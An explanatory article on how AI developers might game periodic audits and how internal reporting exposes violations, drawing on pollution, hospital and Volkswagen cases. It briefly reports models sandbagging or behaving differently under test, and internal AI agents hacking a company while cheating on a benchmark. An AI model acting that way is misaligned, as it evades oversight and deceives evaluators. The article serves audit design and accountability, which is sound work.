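# Gaming of periodic audits and internal reporting of violations at AI developers

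## What audits and staff reports can each reveal

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and hold a model back when safeguards are not ready. Outsiders and many employees have trouble telling whether a company keeps these promises. Much of what they learn about this comes from staff reports and from periodic audits, which examine a company's systems or conduct at intervals. Internal reporting means taking a suspected violation to a manager, a compliance office, the board or a company hotline. Employees can also report to someone outside the company. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it.

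The organisation under audit (the auditee) chooses much of what the auditor sees. Employees see more, but they risk retaliation, meaning any penalty for reporting, from dismissal or loss of equity to exclusion from work. Researchers have measured these problems mostly in older fields such as pollution control, hospitals, finance and factories, because outside auditing of AI developers has barely begun.

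### What a developer can violate

The clearest violation is breaking a law, such as California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they will test their models, what safeguards they will use and when they will hold back. The law also sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

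The most useful commitments in a framework take an if-then form. A company might promise that if a model becomes able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company will raise its defences against theft to a stated level or pause. If it carries on with weaker defences, it has breached its framework.

Other rules are internal. A security rule might allow only a short list of staff and machines to have access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. An engineer who copies them to an unlisted server to save time has broken the rule even if nothing leaks. A release checklist might require a team to test the final version of a model for hacking ability. A team that tests an earlier version and releases the later one has not followed the checklist.

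Auditors can establish some of these breaches far more easily than others. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify even the decision to pause development. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's framework of that year, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. It is hard to see how a company could breach that sentence. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague framework may still test carefully. But a vague framework gives auditors little to check, and the rules precise enough to check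 are often internal ones that the public never sees.

### Who checks, and what they check

Many large companies have an internal audit function, whose staff work apart from the product teams and check whether those teams follow the rules. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for involving an internal audit function. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers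 then fixed.

Most of this outside work tests models. A model test measures what a system can do, such as whether it can write working attack code. An audit of conduct checks whether the company did what it said it would do, so the auditor needs records, logs and interviews as well as the model. Homewood and colleagues call such an audit a compliance review when it measures a company against its own framework. A company can comply fully with a weak framework, so a compliance review does not show whether the framework is good enough. They leave that to a separate adequacy review.

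A correct model test can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as if it stood for the whole. An evaluator may clear the flagship product while staff use a different internal version with wider permissions. Or the company may relax a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test, which changes the risk even though the model is the same. In July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests of the final version could not have caught that incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

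The timing of an audit matters as much as its scope. A one-time check shows how the company behaves on the days of the check. A periodic audit, typically yearly, gives outsiders more reason to think that compliance will last, but Homewood and colleagues warn that a known schedule can lead to "review-time behavior", where employees change their habits around the time of the review. They also discuss reviews triggered by a model release or a serious incident, so that employees take extra care when the risk is present. Continuous monitoring uses automated logging that raises an alert when something changes. Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of checks by how fast things change, with governance and safety culture examined once or twice a year, training runs and releases as they occur, and filters and system settings continuously. When they surveyed practice in December 2025,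 they found that outside assessments were one-off.

### One skipped test

A hypothetical developer's framework requires it to test whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks before giving the model to its own staff. A new model is ready in March, but the test takes two weeks and the coding teams want the model now, so a manager lets them have it. The evaluation team runs the test in April, gets a reassuring result and files the report with the others, months before the outside auditor arrives in November.

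What the auditor finds depends on which records the company hands over. Homewood and colleagues sort these into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would show a sensible policy and a named person in charge of it. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, would include the April report, which a hurried auditor would accept as evidence of compliance. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and message threads, might turn up someone who remembers what happened in March. Technical sources, such as system logs, would reveal the violation to an auditor who compared the date staff first used the model with the date on the report.

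Even then, the auditor has to look at the right model, and auditors generally check only a sample. If the company made forty internal deployments that year and the auditor drew eight at random, the chance of drawing this one would be one in five. If the company picked the eight, it could decide whether to include this one. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can at present substantially shape the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* makes the same point about the voluntary arrangements of autumn 2026.

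An engineer on the evaluation team knows in March, without needing a sample, that the test has not run, and she can see colleagues using the model. She may not know whether an executive granted an exception that the framework allows, or whether other teams do the same thing every month. She also has reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation from managers or peers, the belief that nothing will change, the wish to keep a high salary, and worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. If only four people knew about the missing test, an anonymous report would not hide her identity for long. The fear of retaliation has some basis at real developers. Two employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers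 are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

Some facts are unavailable to both the auditor and the engineer. The April test ran on the April version, so if the company had updated the model since March and kept no copy of the earlier version, nobody can now establish whether that version would have passed. If nobody logged what the model did during those weeks, nobody can recover that either. And unless the manager wrote down his reasons, the auditor and the engineer can only guess whether he forgot the rule or decided to ignore it.

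### What counts as gaming

Audit gaming is anything the auditee does that improves the audit result without improving the conduct the audit is meant to measure. The manager games the audit if he puts a February date on the April report or steers the auditor towards other deployments.

Honest preparation can look similar to gaming. Suppose the company runs its own review in October, discovers the missing test, records the breach, changes the release tool so that it blocks untested models, and tells the auditor all of this in November. Both the audit and the next deployment go better as a result. Homewood and colleagues recommend this sort of internal review before an external audit, mainly to save money. Honest preparation differs from gaming in that the improvement lasts after the audit ends.

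Honest error is harder to separate from gaming, because a wrong date may be a simple mistake. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) quantifies this difficulty by simulating a company that reports a figure over twelve rounds. The simulation is motivated by EU rules that already require large online platforms to publish regular reports and undergo yearly audits. In the version with periodic audits, the auditor checks four of the rounds and flags a report when its figure differs from the true one by more than a set tolerance plus an allowance for chance of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the reported figure and n is the number of cases behind the report.

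Suppose a company claims its filter blocks 90% of harmful requests when the true figure is 85%, and the tolerance is zero. With 1,000 cases, the allowance is about 1.9 percentage points, so the auditor flags the five-point gap. With 100 cases, the allowance grows to about 5.9 points and the same gap passes. Burnat and Davidson call this a granularity failure. In a coverage failure, the company misreports only in the eight rounds that nobody checks. Stricter auditing can lead to false accusations. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest company, four independent checks give about a 19% chance of at least one false accusation. Burnat and Davidson can correct for this, but the correction makes some real misreporting take longer to detect. Their data are synthetic, so the exercise shows that companies could exploit these weaknesses under this rule, but not how often real companies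 do.

AI auditors face a problem that factory inspectors do not, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). The audit result then looks better than the model's ordinary behavior, though no one at the company intended this. Brundage and colleagues want developers and auditors to look for this measurement failure together. A company that knows about the effect and still presents the result as reliable is gaming the audit.

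### The AI Assurance Levels

How much an audit can establish depends on how far the auditor has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on this basis.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, a few interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any intentional concealment |
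| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
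| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Auditors at each level would handle the skipped test differently. An AAL-1 auditor would probably read a signed statement that the company tests its models before internal use and take it largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor checks release checklists and decision records and interviews staff, and would find the March deployment if it fell within the sample. An AAL-3 auditor reviews major deployments and safety exceptions as they happen, so the skipped test would come up in March. AAL-4 is meant for a company that would falsify its logs to hide what it did. Brundage and colleagues take that standard from arms control treaty verification, and even at that level their methods include bounties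 for whistleblowers.

The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1 and counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach that level. Fortune (2026) also compares AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considered AAL-2 feasible for them by the middle of 2026, given investment in audit methods and in protecting trade secrets. It calls AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

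The levels are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested the upper ones against a company that was trying to deceive. The people who proposed them also want more auditing. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded the non-profit AVERI to promote it, and the paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which do this kind of work. Brundage discloses in *The Launch of AVERI* that its donors include current and former employees of frontier developers, though no single donor provides most of the money.

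Outside evaluators have gained deeper access since the paper appeared. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Employee-like access exceeds what AAL-1 requires, but higher levels would also require the auditor to check the company's statements against direct evidence, over months for AAL-2 and years for AAL-3.

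## Complying only when an inspection is expected

A company that knows when an auditor is coming can follow its rules for the visit and neglect them the rest of the time. Suppose a developer promises to read every alert from its misuse filter within 24 hours, and an auditor checks the queue in the first week of each quarter. In the last week of March, a manager moves four engineers onto alerts and they clear the backlog. The auditor arrives in April and records a nearly empty queue. A week later the engineers go back to product work, and by June alerts are waiting ten days. Nobody lied to the auditor and her record is accurate, but it would badly mislead anyone who assumed that week was typical of the quarter.

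Complying only when an inspection is expected works mainly for conduct that is easy to change and leaves a poor record. Engineers can switch tasks in a day, but a company cannot rebuild a data centre's security for just one week. The auditor looked only at the alert queue as it stood. If she had asked for the arrival and closing times of every alert since January, she would have seen the delays, provided the company kept those times and nobody could edit them.

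The obvious remedy is an unannounced inspection, whose date the auditee does not know in advance.

### When a violation pays

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If skipping a test is worth $1 million and the penalty is $4 million, complying is more profitable only if the chance of detection is above 25%. Few managers calculate like this, and many would comply anyway, but a public audit schedule removes the financial deterrent. The company can break the rule between audits, when the chance of detection is zero, so a larger fine makes no difference.

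Now suppose the auditor picks the dates at random and keeps them secret. There are T periods, the auditor checks K of them, and the company breaks the rule in d of them. The auditor misses the violation only if every check lands in one of the T − d clean periods, so the chance of detection is

1 − C(T − d, K) / C(T, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With twelve months and four audits there are 495 possible schedules. If the company is in violation for one month, 330 of those schedules miss it, which leaves a one in three chance of detection. If it is in violation for three months, only 126 schedules miss it and the chance rises to about 75%.

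| Secret audits a year | 1 month in violation | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 17% | 45% | 77% |
| 4 | 33% | 75% | 97% |

Secret audits are therefore much better at catching repeated violations than single ones, but a flat fine can still leave long violations profitable. Suppose a developer faces four secret audits, gains $1 million for each month in violation, and pays a flat fine of $4 million if caught, however long the violation lasted. One month in violation brings in $1 million and costs $1.33 million in fines on average, so the developer loses money. Six months bring in $6 million and cost only $3.88 million on average, so the developer profits. To deter both, the fine would have to apply to each month in which the auditor finds a violation.

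SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, so a developer with a one in three chance of being caught faces an expected fine of at most about $333,000. A large developer could plausibly gain more than that by giving its coding teams a new model a month early. Damage to its reputation could cost it far more than the fine, but only if outsiders learn of the violation.

The formula also assumes that an auditor who encounters a violation recognises it. If she recognises it only half the time, the 75% in the table falls to about 43%. Good records raise the chance of detection, because an audit in November can then uncover a violation from March.

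### Air pollution on days without monitoring

Exploitation of an inspection schedule is normally hard to detect because nobody measures what happens between inspections. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) examines a case where such measurements exist. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a set level. Many monitoring sites sample the air only once every six days, which costs about half as much as daily sampling, and the EPA publishes the calendar a year ahead. NASA satellites pass over the same places every day.

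Zou compared satellite readings around 1,193 such sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days, roughly the difference between a weekday and a weekend. Ordinary weekly patterns cannot explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on a different day of the week each time. The gap also did not appear around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit. When 490 of the six-day sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, even though the six-day calendar continued.

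The average gap of 1.6% combines many days on which nobody had a reason to act with a few on which somebody did. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and it disappeared when readings were far below the standard. An auditor should likewise expect a company to game audits most when it is close to failing, and an average over quiet periods will understate that gaming.

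After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and barely changed on the rest. Zou infers that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without moving that output to other days. Some industries could cut back more easily than others. Counties with many wood product manufacturers, which run at about 60% of capacity, were especially likely to have large pollution gaps between monitored and unmonitored days. Coal power plants often run around the clock, and stopping for a day would be very costly.

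The evidence is strong that the schedule caused the gap, but weaker on who was responsible and what they intended, because satellite data don't show who decided what. Zou suspects that local governments coordinated some of the cuts, because the EPA penalises counties and a factory would not usually know last month's readings. He looked at the public warnings that local governments issue on bad days, asking people to drive less and save energy. A warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, and Zou still has to infer the motive from the timing, but the decision to issue a warning was made by an identifiable agency with something to lose.

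More frequent monitoring helped. Around sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and Zou could not distinguish it from zero, although he did find a response at those far from any daily monitor. Frequent monitoring is less useful if the auditee can turn the instrument off. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for shutdowns timed to avoid bad readings, and flagged clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A developer that runs its own logging has a similar opportunity, so an auditor should treat missing logs as needing an explanation.

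As in Zou's study, AI developers probably comply more when they expect an inspection, since they too have deadlines and some conduct that they can change quickly. The size of Zou's effect does not carry over to them, and nobody has an equivalent of the satellite data for measuring what happens inside an AI company.

### Hospitals during surprise visits

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them every 18 to 36 months in visits that last a week. Losing accreditation can damage a hospital's reputation or even close it. The visits are unannounced, but as AcademyHealth points out, staff know when the inspectors are in the building, and many hospitals train staff in "survey readiness".

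In a 2017 *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, Harvard researchers compared deaths among Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. The study included about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days of admission, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.12 percentage points lower for inspection weeks, or roughly one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points lower.

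The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22 points. To check whether the drop could be due to chance, the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5% of the drops in the shuffled data. Patients in the two groups were similar, and the number of admissions did not change significantly, so there was no sign that hospitals improved their figures by turning people away.

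The better care patients received during the inspection week does not look much like cheating. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard's news article on the study, reports that the effect does not seem to come from the things inspectors focus on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suggest that doctors and nurses were more alert because someone was watching. That could have happened without any administrator planning it, though the data cannot rule out that some did.

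Because the inspections were unannounced, the hospitals could not prepare for a particular date, but staff could still behave differently during the week the inspectors were there. An inspector who reported what she saw would then describe a slightly better hospital than the usual one. The same could happen at an AI developer, without any dishonesty, if engineers follow the release checklist more carefully while an evaluator sits nearby.

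The prospect of a surprise visit can also improve ordinary work. *Does Monitoring Change Teacher Pedagogy and Student Outcomes?* (2024) examined unannounced classroom observations in Washington, D.C. As monitoring intensified, teachers gave more individual attention and put more weight on higher-level learning. When teachers were not subject to observation, their students had lower test scores and more suspensions. AI audits would probably be more useful if another visit were always possible, even the day after the last one.

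### Simulating the auditor and the company

In field studies, researchers can rarely change one audit rule while holding everything else constant. Burnat and Davidson do this in a simulation of twelve rounds, each representing six months. The company tries one of five ways of misreporting its figure, and the auditor uses one of five policies.

Three of the policies differ only in when the auditor checks: once, every third round, or in four rounds that a computer draws at random and then publishes. Under the fourth policy, the auditor checks every third round and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. The fifth begins with two scheduled audits, and if the first shows a gap above 0.04, the auditor checks every round from then on.

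| Strategy | What the company reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The true figure plus 0.05, every time | Every policy catches it at the first audit |
| Cherry-picking | The highest of five defensible estimates | Every policy usually catches it, some after a delay |
| Delay | The figure from two rounds earlier | Detection is slow, and a single audit usually misses it |
| Attrition | The true figure plus 0.05, resting on 100 cases instead of 1,000 | Only the minimum of 500 cases catches it |
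| Off-audit drift | The true figure in audited rounds, plus 0.05 in the rest | No policy catches it while the schedule is public |

The company in the last row behaves like the developer with the alert queue. Choosing the audit dates at random did not help, because the auditor then published them. Increasing audits after a suspicious result did not help either, because the company was honest on both scheduled dates and so produced no suspicious results.

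Burnat and Davidson then kept the random audit dates secret from two simulated companies. One misreported in every round. The other guessed which four rounds the auditor would check and misreported in the remaining eight. The auditor caught both companies in all 30 runs.

This result is less general than it sounds, because neither company tried misreporting only rarely. A company that misreports in all twelve rounds cannot escape detection by four audits. One that misreports in eight escapes only if its four honest rounds are the four audited ones, which has a 1 in 495 chance under the detection formula. By the same formula, a company that misreported in only two rounds would escape about 42% of the time. Keeping the audit schedule secret makes an otherwise safe violation risky, but a cautious company might still accept that risk.

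The attrition strategy relies on the granularity failure described earlier, in which a report based on fewer cases gets a wider tolerance. For a reported figure of 50%, cutting the cases from 1,000 to 100 widens the tolerance from about 0.031 to about 0.098, which is enough to hide the misstatement of 0.05. Under the escalating policy, the gap led the auditor to check every remaining round, but it fell within the wider tolerance each time, so the auditor never formally flagged it.

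The auditor can solve this problem by requiring a minimum sample size. With 500 cases, the tolerance is about 0.044, which is narrow enough to expose the misstatement, and she flags any smaller report regardless of its figure. But she also flags an honest company that has only 200 cases to report, so she needs a way to tell a small service from a large one that has discarded most of its evidence. An auditor of AI safeguards could reduce this difficulty by fixing the number of test prompts before the developer runs the test, since the developer can usually generate more prompts if it has too few.

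These results are synthetic and do not measure any real company. Burnat and Davidson chose numbers that would trigger each weakness and gave neither side any gains or penalties to weigh, so the simulation cannot show which strategy a company would prefer.

### Where random inspection falls short

Economists have found conditions under which secret inspections do worse than announced ones. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) uses the example of police watching for speeding drivers. If many police are hidden along the roads, nobody speeds, but if there are very few, drivers consider the risk tiny and speed everywhere. The police would then do better to announce where they are, because drivers would at least slow down there.

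The same reasoning applies to a company with twelve safety rules and an auditor who has time to check four. Suppose the company gains $1 million from each rule it breaks and pays a $2 million penalty for each violation the auditor finds. If the auditor picks her four rules in secret, the expected penalty is $0.67 million per violation, so the company breaks all twelve. If she announces the four, the company obeys those and breaks the other eight. Secrecy works better once the penalty exceeds $3 million. At $4 million, for example, the expected penalty under secrecy is $1.33 million per violation, so the company obeys all twelve rules, while with an announcement it would still obey only four.

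In Lazear's basic model, every violation is equally tempting. When temptations vary, the best policy can be a mix, in which the authority announces part of the territory and checks at random within it. He gives the example of the California Highway Patrol, which announced before a holiday weekend in 2004 that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one interstate. A weak auditor of AI developers could similarly announce that she will always check protection of the model weights, where a failure might be irreversible, and use the rest of her time for surprise checks.

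Lazear's argument is about deterrence, but audits also gather information. In the $2 million case, the announced audit finds no violations, because the company obeys the four rules that the auditor checks. The secret audit finds four violations, which shows that the company ignores its own framework. Lazear notes that secret tax audits, similarly, may bring in more money through fines even if they deter no cheating. If an audit is mainly meant to tell outsiders how a developer ordinarily behaves, there is a good case for secrecy even when the fines are too small to change that behaviour.

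*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that pays for each inspection of a company whose quality changes over time and depends partly on its effort. When the regulator mainly wants to keep the company working hard, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection next week no matter how long ago the last one was. When it mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because a random inspection may come so soon after the last one that there is little new to learn.

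When both matter, the best policy is a mixture. A company that has just been inspected is not inspected again for a fixed period. After that, the regulator inspects some companies immediately and puts the rest in a pool from which it selects companies for inspection at random.

The holiday is the part that fits AI developers least well. It assumes that quality persists, so that effort made today still shows at the next inspection. This is reasonably true of a well-trained security team, but not of an access rule that an administrator can change in a minute. Varas and colleagues observe that teachers often use surprise quizzes for material that students could cram the night before and scheduled exams for material that takes longer to study. An auditor could likewise use surprise inspections for things that can be changed quickly and scheduled ones for things that take longer to change.

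Fixed inspection dates may also work for a company that is willing to admit its violations. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a company that can report its own violations. In the model, the regulator gets the most compliance from predictable inspections, which it suspends while the company has an admitted violation. This depends on the company disclosing its violations, which a developer intent on gaming audits would not do.

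A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random inspection. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a random set of factories, and also assigned the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to the research network J-PAL's summary of the same title. An earlier version of the paper reports that inspectors were more than twice as likely to cite plants in the treatment group for violating pollution standards. Yet those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

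Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using simulations based on the trial, the researchers estimate that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator had poor information about the plants, so better information might have widened the difference.

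The Gujarat result concerns where inspectors go and the detection formula concerns when they go, so the result does not count against randomly timed audits. An inspector can choose the dirtiest factory and still keep the date secret. With only a handful of frontier developers, an auditor has little need to choose among companies, but she does have to choose which teams, models and rules to check inside each one, and she should base that choice on her suspicions. *Dynamic monitoring under resource constraints* (Solan and Zhao, 2021) studies how an inspector with limited resources can use past behaviour to decide whom to watch. Relying on past behaviour is risky, however, because a company that games its scheduled audits will have an excellent record. It would be sensible to keep some checks purely random, so that a clean record does not exempt a company from inspection.

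### What an auditor could check without notice at an AI developer

Surprise inspections are most useful for checking current conditions, and add little where reliable records exist, because an auditor can read those later. One example of a current condition is the list of people and machines with access to a model's weights. A developer can remove unapproved names the day before a scheduled audit and restore them the day after. If the auditor can check the live list at any time without notice, the developer has to keep unapproved names off it all the time or risk discovery.

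The same goes for internal use of new models. In the case of the skipped test, an auditor could ask on a random day which models the coding teams are using and whether each has a test report. If the teams use the untested model on ten of the year's 250 working days, twelve random checks a year would have about a 39% chance of landing on at least one of those days, and fifty would have about a 90% chance. Since the check is only a query to a computer system, it could also run every day, leaving no unchecked days to exploit. Daily sampling did the same for air pollution but cost roughly twice as much, whereas a daily query costs almost nothing once it is set up.

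It is harder to tell from a log whether staff are vigilant. An auditor could test this with an unannounced drill, sending a fake serious alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing the response. The manager who moved four engineers onto alerts for the first week of April could not prepare in the same way for a drill whose date was unknown. Drills lose their value if staff learn to recognise the fake alerts.

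Outsiders can check some public safeguards without the company's help by opening an ordinary account and, on random days, sending requests that the model should refuse. Like the satellite measurements taken over the pollution monitors, the results do not come from the company being audited. These tests cannot cover models that only staff use, and a company that recognised the account could treat it differently from a customer's.

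Surprise inspections don't suit other kinds of audit work. Thoroughly testing a new model's abilities can take weeks and requires booking staff and computing power, so it makes more sense to tie the test to a release than to a random date. A large training run is too expensive to stop and restart for an audit. Surprising the staff also doesn't prevent a model from recognising a test from its content.

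A company that guards its weights against spies has good reason not to let inspectors on site without notice, and once they are inside, word will spread as it does in a hospital. Evaluators who already work in the building attract less attention, because staff cannot easily tell when they are checking something. Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for AAL-4, their highest assurance level, but a random check of an access list requires far less than the hardware checks at that level. It requires a standing account for someone outside the company and a rule against administrators warning their colleagues when they see the account log in.

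## Showing auditors a different system or selected evidence

A surprise audit is of little use if the auditor examines a different system from the one customers use. Suppose a developer sells access to a model with a strict misuse filter. The filter annoys paying customers, so engineers loosen it for them, but the account the company set up for auditors still runs the strict version. The auditor will find a well-protected model whenever they log in.

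System substitution is a kind of gaming in which the auditor tests one system while other people use another. Her measurements are correct for the system she tests, but she misses any differences between the two, such as in the model's weights, filter, tools or standing instructions from the company. She could expose these differences by opening an ordinary customer account, sending the same requests to both systems and comparing the answers. The mismatch may be accidental, for example if someone forgot to update the audit server, but it becomes gaming if the company notices and keeps quiet.

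A company can also narrow the scope of the audit. The contract might cover only "the public chat model" when the riskiest system is an internal coding agent that can run commands on the company's servers. The auditor reports accurately on the chat model and never sees the agent. To find out what the contract leaves out, she needs a list of the company's systems from a source that nobody prepared for the audit, such as internal records of computing use. If 30% of the year's computing went to models outside her scope, she can at least say so in the report.

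The scope of an audit also affects where a company puts its effort. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model a developer that wants to reduce only the harm an auditor is likely to notice, with as little effort as possible. In one example, the developer knows how closely the auditor will watch each of three equally large harms. If the auditor watches them equally, the developer cuts each by about 16%. If the auditor concentrates on one, the developer cuts that harm by 31% and the others by only 5%, which leaves slightly more total harm than equal attention does. Burnat and Davidson still count the second policy as better, because they treat the closely watched harm as three times as important as either of the others. Their model concerns audits that add noise to statistics to protect people's privacy, but uneven attention alone would create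 the same incentive. A narrow audit can therefore be a good choice if the auditor knows which harms matter most, but not if the company chose the scope.

Selective evidence is harder to notice, because every document may be genuine. A company might test a filter under twelve settings and hand over the three best results, or offer interviews only with staff who admire the safety team. It can also choose a flattering metric. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of 9,800 harmful requests in English and 40% of 200 in Welsh. The company can truthfully report that the filter blocks 97.8% of harmful requests without revealing that it misses most of those in Welsh. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the metrics before anyone sees the results and picking interviewees from the staff directory. She can also draw her own sample from a complete numbered list of test runs and ask the company to explain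 any gaps in the numbering.

Regulators who choose their own searches can still receive selected evidence. Japanese regulators searched for scams in Meta's public library of the advertisements on its platforms. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran those searches itself and deleted the scam ads that came up. Deleting them did some good, but the regulators' results improved far more than Meta's advertising as a whole, and Meta avoided the cost of checking its advertisers systematically. Search terms that no regulator had used before would have given more representative results.

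### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. US law calls such software a defeat device.

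The official test was easy for Volkswagen's software to detect because it follows a fixed procedure, with the car running on rollers in a laboratory. The software's inputs included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

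The researchers who exposed the cars were trying to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to test diesel cars sold in America for this purpose, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to project slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

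*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars in spring 2013, using portable instruments that measured the exhaust as the car drove. The five test routes in California covered motorways, city streets and mountain roads. One car also drove nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, ran two of the cars through the official test in its own laboratory.

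| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the official test | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except for about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

Several innocent explanations did not fit the evidence. The cars showed no fault codes and had driven less than 15,000 miles, so worn-out parts were unlikely. A cold engine pollutes more, but the road tests began with warm engines, which should have made the road results better than the laboratory ones. Car B even met the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, which showed that its emission controls could work outside the laboratory.

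Thompson and colleagues did not allege cheating or name the manufacturers, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. Road measurements could reveal a problem but not its cause or whether anyone intended it. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two cars with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

The team submitted its report in May 2014. Thiruvengadam records a voluntary recall that December and an admission to CARB by Volkswagen engineers on 3 September 2015, almost sixteen months after the report. Volkswagen had at first denied using a defeat device, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017), and employees kept deleting files and other evidence even after the admission. CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* concludes that the company had obtained its certifications illegally.

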